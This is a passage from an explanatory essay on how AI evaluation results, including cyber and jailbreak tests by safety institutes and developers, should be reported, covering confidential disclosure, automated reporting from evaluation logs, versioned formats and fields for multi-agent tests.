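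This is a reasonable compromise, but readers have to trust the party that saw the details. An institute can't independently confirm the quality of its own tests, so another body, such as CAISI, would need to check AISI's results. Confidential sharing also doesn't help academics compare results, though it helps institutes do so. Some developers may have commercial reasons for secrecy too, and Reed and colleagues note that a company's elicitation methods could be valuable to its competitors. An outside reviewer could still tell readers whether the elicitation was thorough.

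The public could also receive comparable information about safeguards without seeing the jailbreaks. Axios reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard benchmark that measures what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, not just whether one exists. The benchmark could help readers interpret findings such as AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

### Burden and ageing formats

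Reporting takes time, and evaluators often have only a few weeks before a release. Reuel and colleagues argue that earlier checklists had little success partly because people had to fill them in by hand. Their system takes information from existing records, including the logs of Inspect, the AISI software that Inspect Cyber runs on. It relies on a shared data format, Every Eval Ever, described in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Software can copy the model's name and the token limit from a log, but the evaluator still has to write down the question, the limits of the test and the result that would change the verdict.

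A fixed format could also become outdated or encourage developers to tailor their work to the form. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warns that models take only months to master tests that researchers had expected to stay difficult for years. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada supports report templates but wants them to remain flexible, and Carro and colleagues chose not to use a rigid format in their breakdown of evaluations.

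Tests have gone out of date much faster than the kinds of information needed to interpret them. Cybench no longer separates the best models, but knowing the scoring rule and the number of attempts would have helped explain the conflicting scores for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and the same details would help explain conflicting scores on a new benchmark today. Numbering each version of the reporting format would let it change while keeping old records readable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already recommends numbered versions for test code, with a new main number for any major change in design.

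In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra could direct up to 64 other agents, so a limit for each agent would be a poor measure of the total effort. Reports on such tests should add fields for the number of agents, whether they could share findings, and their combined token use and cost. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that the next generation of benchmarks should measure the effort or cost of an attack. Prices change quickly, so a report that gives the token count as well as the cost will stay useful for longer.
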